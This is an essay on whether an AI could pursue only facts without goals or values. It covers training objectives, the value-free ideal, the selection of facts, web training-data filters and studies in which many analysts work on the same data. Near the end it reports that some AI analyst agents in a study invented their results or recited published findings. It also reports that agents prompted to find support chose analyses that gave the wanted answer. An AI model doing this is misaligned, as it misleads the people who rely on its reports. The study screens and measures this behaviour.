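# Can an AI pursue only the truth? Goals, values and the idea of purely factual data

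## What the question means: facts, values, goals and intentions

AI safety researchers and philosophers of science have both asked whether an artificial intelligence could deal only in facts, without goals or values. Safety researchers care about the question because a system without goals would have no reason to push the world in any particular direction. For philosophers of science, it grows out of an older argument about whether human research can be free of moral and political values. That argument also applies to machine learning programs, because they too draw general conclusions from limited data. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson cites a 2018 Pew survey of public opinion in which 40% of respondents thought that computer programs could make decisions without human bias, while 58% thought that programs would always reflect it.

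Suppose someone had asked an AI system in 2005 for "just the facts" about the sleeping pill Ambien. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved it in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, although the clinical trials had not allowed for average differences in metabolism between the sexes. Some twenty years after the approval, according to a 2013 news report on which Johnson relies, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should have had, and that many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. If the system had answered with the dose on the label, it would have stated a fact about what the label recommended, but a woman who followed it could still have crashed her car.

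A request for just the facts raises two questions. The first is whether the system has a goal, such as selling the pill or keeping the user talking, that guides which answer it picks. The second is whether its selection and reasoning could have rested on facts alone. Somebody decided that sex did not need separate analysis, and somebody has to decide how rare a side effect must be before an answer can leave it out. The two questions can have different answers. A printed table of doses has no goals, but people made all of those decisions in producing it. A chess engine picks its moves in order to win, but its estimate of who is ahead may be as accurate as anybody's.

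### What counts as a fact

A fact is a way the world is, regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* presents an ideal in which scientific claims are objective to the extent that they faithfully describe such facts, but notes that few philosophers have fully endorsed it.

Part of the difficulty is that we use some words to describe and judge at the same time. The time a body takes to clear half of a dose is plausibly a plain fact. But to call a pill "safe" is both to describe it and to judge that its remaining risk is acceptable. In *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, Elliott discusses such mixed claims, including claims about well-being or poverty, and the usual remedy of stating the definition, for example, that "safe" means fewer than one user in so many thousand suffers serious harm. The definition makes the claim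 clearer but doesn't explain why this threshold is the one worth reporting, and Elliott counts that choice as value-laden too.

### Goals, intentions and training objectives

A goal is an outcome that a system selects its outputs to bring about, even as circumstances change. A ball rolling down a hill has no goal in this sense, because if a wall stops it, it does nothing to get round the wall. A thermostat has a goal in a very thin sense, because it holds a room at 20 degrees whatever the weather. An intention is a goal that the system itself represents and acts on, as opposed to a purpose its makers had for it. It is debatable whether the bent strip of metal in a thermostat represents 20 degrees, but the wish for a warm house plainly belongs to the householder.

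An agent is a system that chooses actions because of their expected effects on the world. A predictor only outputs probabilities for statements or events. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is a proposal from the research organisation LawZero for a predictor without goals. It treats agency as a matter of degree with three components. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. Intelligence covers learning, memory and inference. On this account, a highly intelligent system could still have very little agency, as a "pure" fact-finder would have to.

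An obvious objection to this is that every machine learning system has an objective by construction. A training objective is the quantity that training adjusts a model to improve. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, to read handwritten digits from zip codes on US mail. The training procedure compared the network's ten outputs with the correct label, computed the mean squared error, and adjusted the numbers to reduce it. Once training ends, that calculation stops, leaving a fixed rule that turns an image into a digit.

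One way to tell whether the fixed rule has a goal is to change the circumstances. Suppose a postal worker accidentally swaps the bins for 4 and 9. A system that had the goal of getting mail delivered, and could learn of the swap, would start answering "9" when it saw a 4. The digit reader keeps answering "4". It has a training objective (low error) and its makers had a purpose for it (sorted mail), but its behaviour can be explained without a goal of its own. A training objective doesn't rule out a goal either, since training might produce a model that does pursue some outcome, perhaps one different from anything its makers wrote down. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but that developers can easily make it goal-directed by training it further on instructions or rewards.

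A system with no goals can still carry its designers' values, and a little arithmetic shows how. Take a classifier that states the probability that a mole is cancerous, and suppose that among moles which look alike to it a fraction *p* are. A standard training objective, log likelihood, penalises the classifier by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever turned out to be true. The average penalty is lowest when the stated probability *q* equals *p*. Now let the designers count every cancer twice. The average penalty becomes

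−2*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*),

which is lowest at *q* = 2*p*/(1 + *p*). If a fifth of the moles are cancerous, the classifier will report one third.

Fornasiere and colleagues use a classifier with this kind of double weighting as an example of one that has a preference, unlike the unweighted classifier. It seems more exact to attribute the preference to the designers. The extra weight reflects somebody's judgement that a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm. The classifier does not select its outputs to bring anything about, and it would output one third whether or not any doctor acted on the number.

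Even an unweighted objective is a human choice. In *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025), Sterkenburg points out that LeCun's group used mean squared error partly for convenience, because the more natural measure, a plain count of mistakes, lacks the well-behaved derivatives that the training method needs. Sterkenburg therefore reads any claim that an algorithm is value-laden as a claim about its engineers' design choices, since it is unclear what it would mean for the algorithm itself to choose.

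### Epistemic values and the value-free ideal

An epistemic value is a standard thought to bear on truth or knowledge. The best-known list comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who in 1977 named five: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Anyone who fits a curve to scattered measurements has to weigh accuracy against simplicity, because a more complicated curve passes closer to the points. Non-epistemic values are moral, political or practical standards such as fairness, safety or profit. A value-laden choice is one that somebody makes, or would have to justify, partly on the basis of non-epistemic values.

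Philosophers disagree about whether epistemic values can be separated from social and political ones. Helen Longino argued in the 1990s that even Kuhn's standards are partly political. Consistency with accepted theory, for instance, favours whatever social assumptions the accepted theories already contain. Johnson reads the Ambien case the same way: researchers treated the male body as the standard case for the sake of simplicity, and in doing so ranked men over women. The example is less decisive than it looks, because giving women nearly double the right dose is a mistake about metabolism, and a trial that measured women separately would have exposed it without any appeal to justice. Daniel Steel, whose definition Elliott reports, counts a value as epistemic only where it promotes the attainment of truth, and by that test simplicity was not an epistemic value in the Ambien trials. The distinction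 can be stated clearly, but it is hard to apply because, as Elliott says, working scientists often cannot know which of their standards are promoting truth in a given case.

The value-free ideal is the view that non-epistemic values may guide which questions people study but not which conclusions they draw. Following Max Weber, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates four stages of research: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and applying the result. Nearly everyone grants that values shape the first and last stages. The ideal excludes non-epistemic values only from the middle two, and it allows epistemic values at every stage. Under the ideal, a company may study insomnia because it expects to profit from a sleeping pill, but the expected profit should not affect how it gathers evidence or whether it concludes that the pill works.

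The ideal concerns what researchers ought to do. The value-neutrality thesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, is the companion claim that they can do it, "at least in principle". A machine that reasoned from facts and epistemic standards alone would be good evidence for the thesis. Sikorski and Liu, in *Non-epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, think something close to it already exists. They point to the Robot Scientist, a 2004 system that proposes hypotheses, designs and conducts experiments, and interprets the results. They argue that only epistemic values enter into how it constructs and tests hypotheses. Someone chose what the robot would study, which the ideal has always allowed. A critic would instead ask who set the amount of evidence at which the robot gives up a hypothesis.

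Elliott reports that most philosophers who work on the subject no longer think the ideal is tenable, and reviews six lines of argument against it. Two of them recur throughout the debate about AI. The first is that finite data are always compatible with several general conclusions. The second is that anyone who accepts a conclusion risks harm if it is false. Sikorski, who defends the ideal, says that most philosophers treated it as obsolete for thirty years but that some have recently begun to view it more favourably.

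### Causes and reasons

Some of this disagreement arises because "value-laden" has several meanings. Ward (2021), in *On "Value-Laden" Science*, separated four ways a value can relate to a choice. It can be a reason that motivates the person choosing, a reason that justifies the choice, a cause of the choice, or a good that the choice affects.

*What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, a later handbook chapter by Ward, gives an example of causal influence that complements the Ambien story. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health adopted a policy encouraging researchers to collect data on sex and analyse their results by it, because it was concerned that biomedical research had long excluded female organisms. A scientist who follows this guidance without knowing its history makes choices caused by a concern for equality, though that concern is not one of her motives. Her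 conclusions may well be more accurate as a result. Ward's example of affected goods is a storm-surge model that local governments use to decide on evacuation orders, so decisions about the model affect who lives. Motivating and justifying reasons differ when a politician who owns a nursing home company votes for better health benefits for the elderly out of a desire for profit, while the needs of the elderly may justify the vote.

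Sterkenburg applies the distinction to machine learning. As a claim about causes, "algorithms are value-laden" is true of practically all algorithms and therefore uninteresting, since people build them because they care about some problem, and people use the results. The dispute is about reasons, and specifically whether engineers could make and defend every choice in the design of a learning algorithm on epistemic grounds. Sterkenburg concludes that epistemic reasons are real and justify much of the design, but that practical considerations inevitably enter once somebody has to build the algorithm.

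The requirements for a value-free system to be "possible in principle" therefore depend on what "value-free" means, and both meanings exclude any system worth having. If it means that the system's outputs affect no goods, its answers can't make a difference to anybody. If it means that no one's values had any causal influence on the system, then caring about something can't have led anyone to build it or record its data.

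The test of motives is much easier to pass. Engineers need only act from epistemic motives where the evidence settles a choice and flip a coin where it does not, as several philosophers have suggested. Others, including P. D. Magnus, answer that people decide to flip a coin for practical reasons, as when someone who cannot choose between two restaurants flips one to get to lunch sooner. Ward replies that the motive for flipping is not a motive for the option that comes up, and on this reading flipping a coin seems to pass the test.

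Justification is harder, because each choice would need an adequate defence that cites only facts and epistemic values. A coin toss cannot provide this defence because, as Ward argues, choosing at random means declining to justify the choice. Sterkenburg notes that where epistemic reasons do not settle a choice, there may be no justification of any kind, so it does not follow that moral or political values must fill every gap.

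Johnson asks whether an engineer could defend an algorithm's design without appealing to moral or political values. To rule out easy answers, she sets aside imaginary algorithms that run on invented data and affect nobody, and she supposes that the engineer is superhuman and has no worldly interests, so nobody could fault the engineer's motives.

Ten cases test these questions. Collecting every fact without a question in mind tests whether facts alone can determine what is relevant. Giving the same data to different analysts and AI agents shows how far the data determine a conclusion, and an ideal learner that only updates on evidence shows whether flawless reasoning would settle the rest. A risk score for reoffending raises the question of how to weigh errors that harm different people. An agent whose only goal is knowledge tests whether wanting the truth is harmless, and a forecaster whose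 forecasts change the outcome tests whether it is possible to predict events without steering them. A language model trained to predict text tests whether goals can arise without anyone intending them, and Scientist AI tests whether designers can keep goals out. Grok and Grokipedia test what a company's promise of truth-seeking means in practice, and the United States rule on federal AI tests whether a government can write truth-seeking and neutrality into a contract.

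## Collecting every fact without a question

A machine might record facts with no instruction about what they are for, and start to theorise only when the record is complete. People often credit this plan to Francis Bacon, the English statesman and philosopher. In *Novum Organum* (1620), Bacon complained that scholars leapt from a few observations to sweeping principles, and he proposed generalising gradually from particulars instead. In his worked example, heat, the investigator first lists things that are hot, such as sunlight, flame, horse dung and quicklime sprinkled with water, then similar things that are not, such as moonlight, and then cases in which heat comes in degrees. Next he strikes out every explanation that conflicts with the lists. Bacon concluded that heat is a kind of motion. He expected the method to leave little to individual cleverness, and many people hope for the same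 from a machine.

Bacon's investigator did have a question, though, because every list is about heat. Bacon compared people who only collect to ants, and preferred the bee, which gathers material and then digests it. He also published a catalogue of 130 subjects he wanted facts about, and told the collectors to leave out quotations from ancient authors, scholarly disputes and superstitious stories.

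In 1924 the economist A. B. Wolfe imagined a mind of superhuman power that would start with no question and record all facts, "without selection or a priori guess as to their relative importance". The philosopher Carl Hempel quoted Wolfe in *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966) to show that such an inquiry could not finish, because new facts keep arriving until the end of the world, or even begin, because the facts up to today are already endless. Each grain of sand on each beach has a shape, a weight, a distance from every other grain, and a constantly changing distance from the centre of the moon. A faster computer would not help, because every entry in its record is another fact to record.

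Hempel argued that facts are relevant only to a hypothesis, so a machine told to collect the relevant facts would need a hypothesis as well as a problem. His example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna who wanted to know why childbed fever killed 11.4% of the mothers in the first maternity division in 1846 and 2.7% in the second, next door. Semmelweis investigated a priest's route through the wards, because someone had suggested that the priest's bell frightened the patients to death, and he investigated the position in which women gave birth. In 1847 a colleague died of a similar illness after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. This made it relevant that medical students came to the first division straight from dissecting corpses. Semmelweis made them wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and by 1848 the two divisions had nearly equal death rates. A collection of all the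 facts about the deaths would have included the priest's route, the students' hands and the colour of the curtains, with nothing to show that the hands were important.

Hempel's argument proves a little less than he claimed. The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent decades measuring the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler later used those measurements to support elliptical orbits, a hypothesis that Tycho never held. So people can usefully gather facts before anyone has thought of the hypothesis they will support. But Tycho still chose what to measure by asking a question, which was where the planets are.

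Karl Popper made the same point to a group of physics students in Vienna. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he recalls telling them to take pencil and paper, observe carefully, and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. Popper concluded that observation needs a chosen object, a task and a point of view. He also tells of a man who wrote down everything he noticed throughout his life and left the notebooks to the Royal Society as scientific evidence. Popper remarks that beetles are worth collecting but observations are not. The argument also applies to a camera left running. The camera has no interests, but somebody pointed it in one direction and built it to record visible light at a set frame rate.

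In *The Advancement of Science* (1993), Philip Kitcher pointed out that truths are very easy to get. You can describe the colours of the objects on your desk, or join a true sentence by "or" to any other sentence, and never run out. He argued that science aims at significant truths. An instruction to pursue "only the truth" gives an AI no reason to prefer finding a cure for malaria to counting grains of sand.

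### Similarity and the ugly duckling

A machine that recorded whatever its sensors deliver could not use logic alone to sort those facts into natural groups of similar things. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved this in the 1960s and called the result the ugly duckling theorem, because it implies that the duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

The smallest case has two yes-or-no features, such as whether a bird is white and whether it swims. These give four kinds of bird: a swan (white, swims), a hen (white, doesn't swim), a grey cygnet (not white, swims) and a crow (neither). A predicate is anything true or false of a bird that can be stated in these terms, including combinations such as "white or swims". Each predicate picks out a set of the four kinds, and there are 2⁴ = 16 such sets, so there are 16 predicates. A predicate true of both the swan and the hen can be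 either true or false of each of the other two kinds, so the swan and the hen share 2 × 2 = 4 predicates, and the same count holds for every other pair.

| Pair | Predicates true of both |
|---|---|
| Swan and hen | white; white or swims; white or doesn't swim; white or not white |
| Swan and crow | white exactly if it swims; white or doesn't swim; not white or swims; white or not white |

The swan and the hen are both white, while the swan and the crow differ on both recorded features, yet each pair shares exactly four predicates. With *n* features there are *N* = 2ⁿ kinds and 2ᴺ predicates. Any two different kinds share 2ᴺ⁻² of those predicates, so adding features never makes one pair share more than another.

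A language could treat "white exactly if it swims" as a basic feature, even though it looks like a trick next to "white" in ours. Suppose its word for such birds were "matched". Its speakers could record whiteness and matchedness, and define swimming as a combination of the two. In their records the swan and the crow would share a basic feature, and the swan and the cygnet would share none. Both vocabularies describe the same birds equally accurately. To say that the swan is more like the hen than like the crow, someone or something has to count certain features for more than others.

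Watanabe's theorem counts kinds as logical possibilities and ignores how often each occurs, a limit that its users sometimes overlook. If a farmyard contains only swans and crows, whiteness predicts swimming perfectly there, and that is a fact about the farmyard. Frequencies can therefore give a factual reason to count some features more, although inferring future frequencies from past ones requires a prior. Frequencies are also available only for features that somebody has already decided to record.

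### From selection to values

So any collector must select. Showing that any collector must also have values takes a further argument, which many writers omit. The selection rule might be purely intellectual, and three candidates for such a rule are curiosity, predictive usefulness and information gain.

Information gain is the most precise of them. Uncertainty over a set of possible answers is measurable in bits by the entropy

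*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each answer, and the gain from an observation is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. A fair coin toss resolves one bit. A machine that simply maximised this quantity would find that recording a thousand coin tosses gains a thousand bits, while learning whether Ambien impairs driving the next morning, at even odds beforehand, gains one. It would toss coins for ever. The usual repair is to measure the information that an observation gives about some chosen quantity, such as the effect of the pill. The coins then score zero, but somebody has had to choose the quantity.

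Predictive usefulness runs into the same difficulty. Whether a bird swims helps predict whether it has webbed feet, and how well it does so is a matter of fact. But a feature that predicts feet well may predict the bird's price badly, so the machine needs a list of things worth predicting. One could tell it to prefer features that predict as many other things as possible. That rule rewards broad scope, one of Kuhn's epistemic values, and would favour physics over an inventory of sand. But the machine would still need a way to count "things", and the count depends on how finely somebody divides them.

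In 1993, Kitcher thought that the search for unified explanations could identify certain truths as significant on purely intellectual grounds. By *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he had come to think that significance depends on people's practical concerns and natural curiosity, and that no ranking of truths is independent of all such interests. An intelligent species with different senses and needs might find our textbooks accurate but mostly uninteresting.

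Defenders of value-free inquiry have a good reply, which can draw on Kitcher's own comparison of theories to maps. The map of the London Underground shows which stations connect and distorts the distances between them, while a street map does the reverse. The mapmaker's purpose determines what goes on the map, but not whether a line runs from Victoria to Green Park. The value-free ideal already allows people to choose questions according to their interests, so on this view Hempel, Popper and Kitcher have shown nothing that its defenders deny.

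The best reply is that choosing what to collect also limits what anyone can conclude later. Nobody could have found the problem with Ambien, for example, in records that left out the patients' sex. But this doesn't make the conclusions false. A careful reasoner could still report the average effect in that group of patients without claiming anything about women. Problems arise when someone treats the average as enough for writing a prescription, which is a judgement about what matters to the patient.

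The argument from selection shows that facts alone do not determine what is worth recording. It does not show that the standard for selection must be moral or political, or that the collecting machine must have a goal. A machine could select facts by a fixed rule, or at random from a list someone gave it, without trying to achieve anything.

### A training set drawn from the web

Developers who gather text to train language models come closest to Wolfe's collector. Most of that text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has copied public web pages since 2007. Common Crawl copies pages without a hypothesis, and the models trained on them have to answer questions that nobody had in mind when the pages were saved. If facts could be collected without a question, one would expect it to happen here.

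Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, has one of the best-documented pipelines. Its developers publish their data and code along with the models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how they started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots covering 2013 to 2024, then removed documents in the following steps. The percentages in the first seven rows are shares of the original pool, and those in the last four are shares of the documents left at that point.

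| Step | What it removes | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Spam and adult sites, by banned words in the web address | 0.9% |
| Length | Very short and very long pages | 40.4% |
| Symbols | Pages with too few letters and digits | 22.1% |
| Repetition | Pages that repeat themselves | 12.5% |
| Line rules | Lines such as "items in cart", and pages left empty without them | 2.8% |
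| Language | Pages that a classifier does not score as English | 2.4% |
| Sentence rules | Pages with many oddly capitalised or otherwise suspect sentences | 3.7% |
| Exact duplicates | All copies of a page but one | 67% of documents |
| Near duplicates | Pages that differ only in details such as headers | 23% of documents |
| Repeated passages | Long strings that recur across pages | 14% of text |
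| Quality score | The lowest-scoring pages within each topic | 40% |

The figure for language is low partly because the team ran the language classifier late, as it was slow. An earlier step might already have removed a page in Turkish for some other reason. After deduplication, 9.7 billion documents remained. The web portion of the final training mix drew on 3.15 billion, or about one in eighty of the documents in the original crawl.

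Many of these rules are harmless, since a model learns very little from a page that says only "read more...". But none of the steps checks whether a page's claims are true. A well-written page of quack medicine can pass every one of them, and a correct table of drug doses might fail for having too few sentences.

The quality score comes from a classifier, a small program that learned to tell good examples from ordinary web pages. For the good examples, Ettinger and colleagues used OpenHermes-2.5, a set of largely machine-written answers to instructions; ELI5, a set of explanations from a Reddit forum for simple answers to hard questions; and two collections of chatbot conversations. "Quality" here means resemblance to these texts. The classifier puts weights on words and phrases, which provides the unequal weighting that Watanabe's theorem calls for, and those weights come from the developers'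 choice of good examples. In the final mix, the developers repeated the highest-scoring text up to seven times.

FineWeb, an earlier dataset from the company Hugging Face, used a different standard. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) cut Common Crawl to 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with basic filters, to 20 trillion by removing duplicates, and to 15 trillion with further rules. To make a smaller version, FineWeb-Edu, they used the language model Llama 3 to grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a classifier to imitate the grades. The prompt focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge because Llama might otherwise have favoured research abstracts. They kept only pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. A threshold of 2 would have left 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

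### How far the facts settle "quality"

An engineer could defend these choices as factual by saying that "quality" is shorthand for whatever text produces a better model, which anyone can test by experiment. Penedo and colleagues did so at every stage, training models that differed only in their data and comparing their scores on a fixed set of tests. They had assumed that removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once would help. In a snapshot from 2013, this removed about 90% of the text, and a model trained on the removed text did better than one trained on the text that was kept, which had more advertisements and lists of keywords. The team therefore removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, a correction that followed from the measurements and not from anyone's values.

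Later work has continued to find such mistakes. *FLUX* (2026) removed bad lines where earlier pipelines threw away whole pages, and ended up with 11.1% more text than FineWeb after deduplication and higher test scores. The older filters were discarding text that was useful by their own standard.

The measurements depend on the choice of tests. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, a dataset whose filter favours conversational explanation. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on school-style exams, and the one trained on DCLM did better on tests of common sense. Ettinger and colleagues tested the mix of topics more directly. They trained many tiny models on different mixes, used the results to predict which mix would do best, and repeated the search for three purposes. The score is the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of the correct answers, so lower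 is better.

| Mix of topics | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| Chosen for question answering | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| Chosen for mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Chosen for code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |

All three chosen mixes beat the unselected one in every column, so anyone who cares about some combination of these three skills has a purely factual reason to reject the web's own proportions. But each chosen mix is the best at something, so the facts don't determine which of the three to use. The developers settled on a compromise that minimises the average over their own suite of tests, so the make-up of the suite determined how much cookery, religion and software the model would read about. In the terms of Hempel's argument, the question that guided the collection was which text would raise the scores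 on that suite.

A filter designed for one purpose can discard much of the data needed for another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that standard web filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the text in each of its collections of science, code and mathematics pages. These filters select for ordinary prose, and a page of equations contains little of it.

Developers also remove some data for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. Ettinger and colleagues collected academic PDF files, respecting paywalls and site owners' wishes about crawling. They then removed 4.9% of the remaining files because these contained personal information not meant for the public, such as bank statements. A bank statement is almost purely factual, but the team removed such files out of concern for the people they belonged to. *CuraWeb* (2026) includes a moral standard, safety, in its quality score.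 Its model grades each page for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and a page that falls short on any of the four is removed. This step reduced the collection from 34.2 to 23.2 billion documents.

Older audits show that such choices can have unintended effects. Google researchers built C4, a widely used training set, from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. One of their rules discarded every page that contained any word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, reconstructed the dataset with and without this rule. The blocklist removed 30 million of 395 million documents (8%) and 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The share of tokens was larger presumably because long pages are more likely to contain a listed word. The rule disproportionately removed pages written in African American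 English and pages about gay and transgender people. A reader of C4 would get a false impression of how often people write about these subjects, even if every remaining page were accurate.

OpenAI trained the quality filter for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored on average 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and the use of "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. The scores did not correspond to independent ratings of how factual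 different news sources are.

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that quality filtering "necessarily implies a value judgment". Their evidence shows only that the makers of this filter treated certain publications as the standard without saying why, and that the standard was a poor guide to accuracy. A filter that tracked accuracy would avoid the second criticism but not the first, because its makers would still have to decide how many accurate pages about elections to include for each accurate page about food. The editors of an AI-written encyclopedia have the same problem when they pick its sources.

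Like the digit reader, the filter has no goal of its own. The purposes came from the developers and ranged from getting higher scores to protecting strangers' bank details.

### The belief that machine learning needs no theory

Many people believe that enough data would make such choices unnecessary. In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired* magazine, claimed in his essay "The End of Theory" that with enough data the numbers "speak for themselves" and scientists no longer need hypotheses. The philosopher of science Mel Andrews argues against this view in *The Immortal Science of ML* (2025). Andrews finds milder versions of it among working scientists. A 2019 report by the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, for example, described the standard use of machine learning in science as looking for hidden patterns in a large dataset without considering where the data came from.

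Andrews calls the aspiration behind such statements the theory-free ideal, by analogy with the value-free ideal, and uses "theory" to mean any prior conception of the thing under study. Andrews argues that inductive inference, which draws conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones, always needs background assumptions, if only because calling two events "instances of the same phenomenon" already requires a concept of the phenomenon. Machine learning is a formal method of inductive inference, so it needs background assumptions too. Andrews locates them in how people frame the problem, gather the data, design the model, train it and judge the result.

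The first of two case studies is AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It is probably the most celebrated success of machine learning in science, and it depends on knowledge of biology throughout. Along with the sequence, the system receives the known shapes of a few similar proteins and an alignment of related sequences from other organisms. The alignment helps because two distant positions in the chain that tend to change together over evolution probably touch when the protein folds. The designers also wrote biochemistry into the training objective, which penalizes pieces that face the wrong way and chemical bonds with impossible angles. They knew the system worked because its predictions matched structures that other scientists had determined by experiment.

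The second study concerns single-cell transcriptomics, the measurement of which genes are active in individual cells. A dataset can have hundreds of thousands of dimensions. A popular procedure compresses it first to a few dozen dimensions and then, using a technique called t-SNE or another called UMAP, to a two-dimensional plot in which researchers look for clusters of similar cells. Its users recommend it as free of human bias. In 2021, Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested the procedure on a simple shape whose structure they knew. The shape was unrecognisable in the plot, which also showed groupings absent from the original. They recommended methods aimed at a specific question, and noted that these require an explicit assumption about which measure of distance between cells is appropriate. This is an example of Watanabe's problem, because the plotting software also uses a distance measure,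 which its users had not chosen for any biological reason.

The two cases are at best suggestive evidence that the theory-free ideal does harm. Researchers could check AlphaFold 2's predictions against known structures, but they usually have no known answers against which to check a plot made for exploration. The difference in success may therefore owe more to the availability of answers than to attitudes to theory. The amount of built-in theory can also shrink. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, does without the penalties for impossible bonds because its different architecture learned the chemical constraints from examples. Andrews's general argument still holds, since those examples were protein structures that biologists had measured and catalogued. But the argument doesn't settle how much theory a system needs, and that amount seems to be changing.

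The late philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a harder problem for Andrews. A neural network constructs its own internal features, which may correspond to no human concept, so it might seem that the machine now does the selecting. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives the example of psychiatry, where experts used to choose which features of a brain scan mattered, such as the thickness of the cortex, and where a network can now derive features directly from the image. Ratti replies to Humphreys that scientists still control other important parts of the process. An error Ratti describes shows why they need to. A network may learn to sort images into "cancer" and "not cancer" by a non-medical mark that happens to appear on sick patients' images. The mark predicts well within that dataset, and relying on it is a mistake only because the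 doctors wanted to know about tumours.

Showing that machine learning depends on theory is not enough to show that it depends on values, and Andrews explicitly takes no position on the value-free ideal. Rehak (2025) goes further in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, claiming that all AI applications contain political and value-laden decisions. As a claim about causes, this is true of practically any algorithm, as Sterkenburg noted. It is much less plausible as a claim about the reasons for each technical choice. AlphaFold 2's penalty for impossible bond angles is based on protein chemistry, and a designer with quite different politics would have had the same reason to include it.

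## Different analysts and AI agents given the same data

Once everyone has agreed on the data, only their reasoning can differ. To test whether competent reasoners then reach the same answer, researchers have given many teams the same dataset and the same question.

In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) recounts that 20 teams found statistically significant evidence of bias and 9 did not. The estimates ranged from modestly negative to strongly positive. In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. According to the review article *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, no two teams prepared the images in the same way, and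 this affected their conclusions.

The most detailed study tested the claim that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same opinion surveys from 31 countries, along with immigration figures. The teams that obtained numerical results produced 1,253 statistical models. Just over half of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration. Of the 89 conclusions in total, the hypothesis was rejected in 54, supported in 23 and judged untestable with these data in 12.

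Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had faced, such as which countries to include. Those decisions explained only 2.6% of the variance in the estimates. The researchers' expertise and opinions explained at most another 1.2%, and 95.2% remained unexplained. The same code run on the same data gives practically the same estimate every time, so the unexplained variance must come from the teams' choices rather than chance. These are choices too rare to analyse, or choices whose effect depends on other choices.

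Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses under one name. They could combine six areas of policy with at least two measures of immigration, so it would have been surprising if their results had not varied. Engzell also noted that much of the variation was among results from the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, calculated that differences between teams made up 11.2% of the total variation, and conceded that nobody yet knew how far a more specific hypothesis would reduce that share.

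### AI agents as analysts

Language-model agents can write and run their own code, which makes it practical to repeat such experiments thousands of times. Bertran and colleagues partly met Engzell's objection by specifying the exact quantity each agent had to estimate, such as the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card between dark- and light-skinned players. They used Silberzahn's football data, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys with a question about television news and political views. The agents ran on four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Each agent received one of five personas. One was neutral, one doubted the hypothesis, one was confident of it, and two had instructions to search for supporting evidence, one of them by any means.

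In pilot runs, some agents had invented their results and others had recited published findings from memory. Bertran and colleagues therefore had another AI model read the full transcript of every run. It passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs, or 67%. Even among these, the estimates for television news ranged from negative to positive, although the quantity to be estimated had been fixed. A further test gave more support to Engzell's view. When agents received the written method of one of Silberzahn's teams, their estimates clustered around that team's result.

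Depending on the dataset, the most determined searchers' runs supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than the doubters' runs. These searchers had a goal in the full sense, since they selected analyses that gave the result they wanted, and the goal came from the person who wrote the prompt. The neutral agents had no such instruction and still disagreed, so disagreement does not require a goal.

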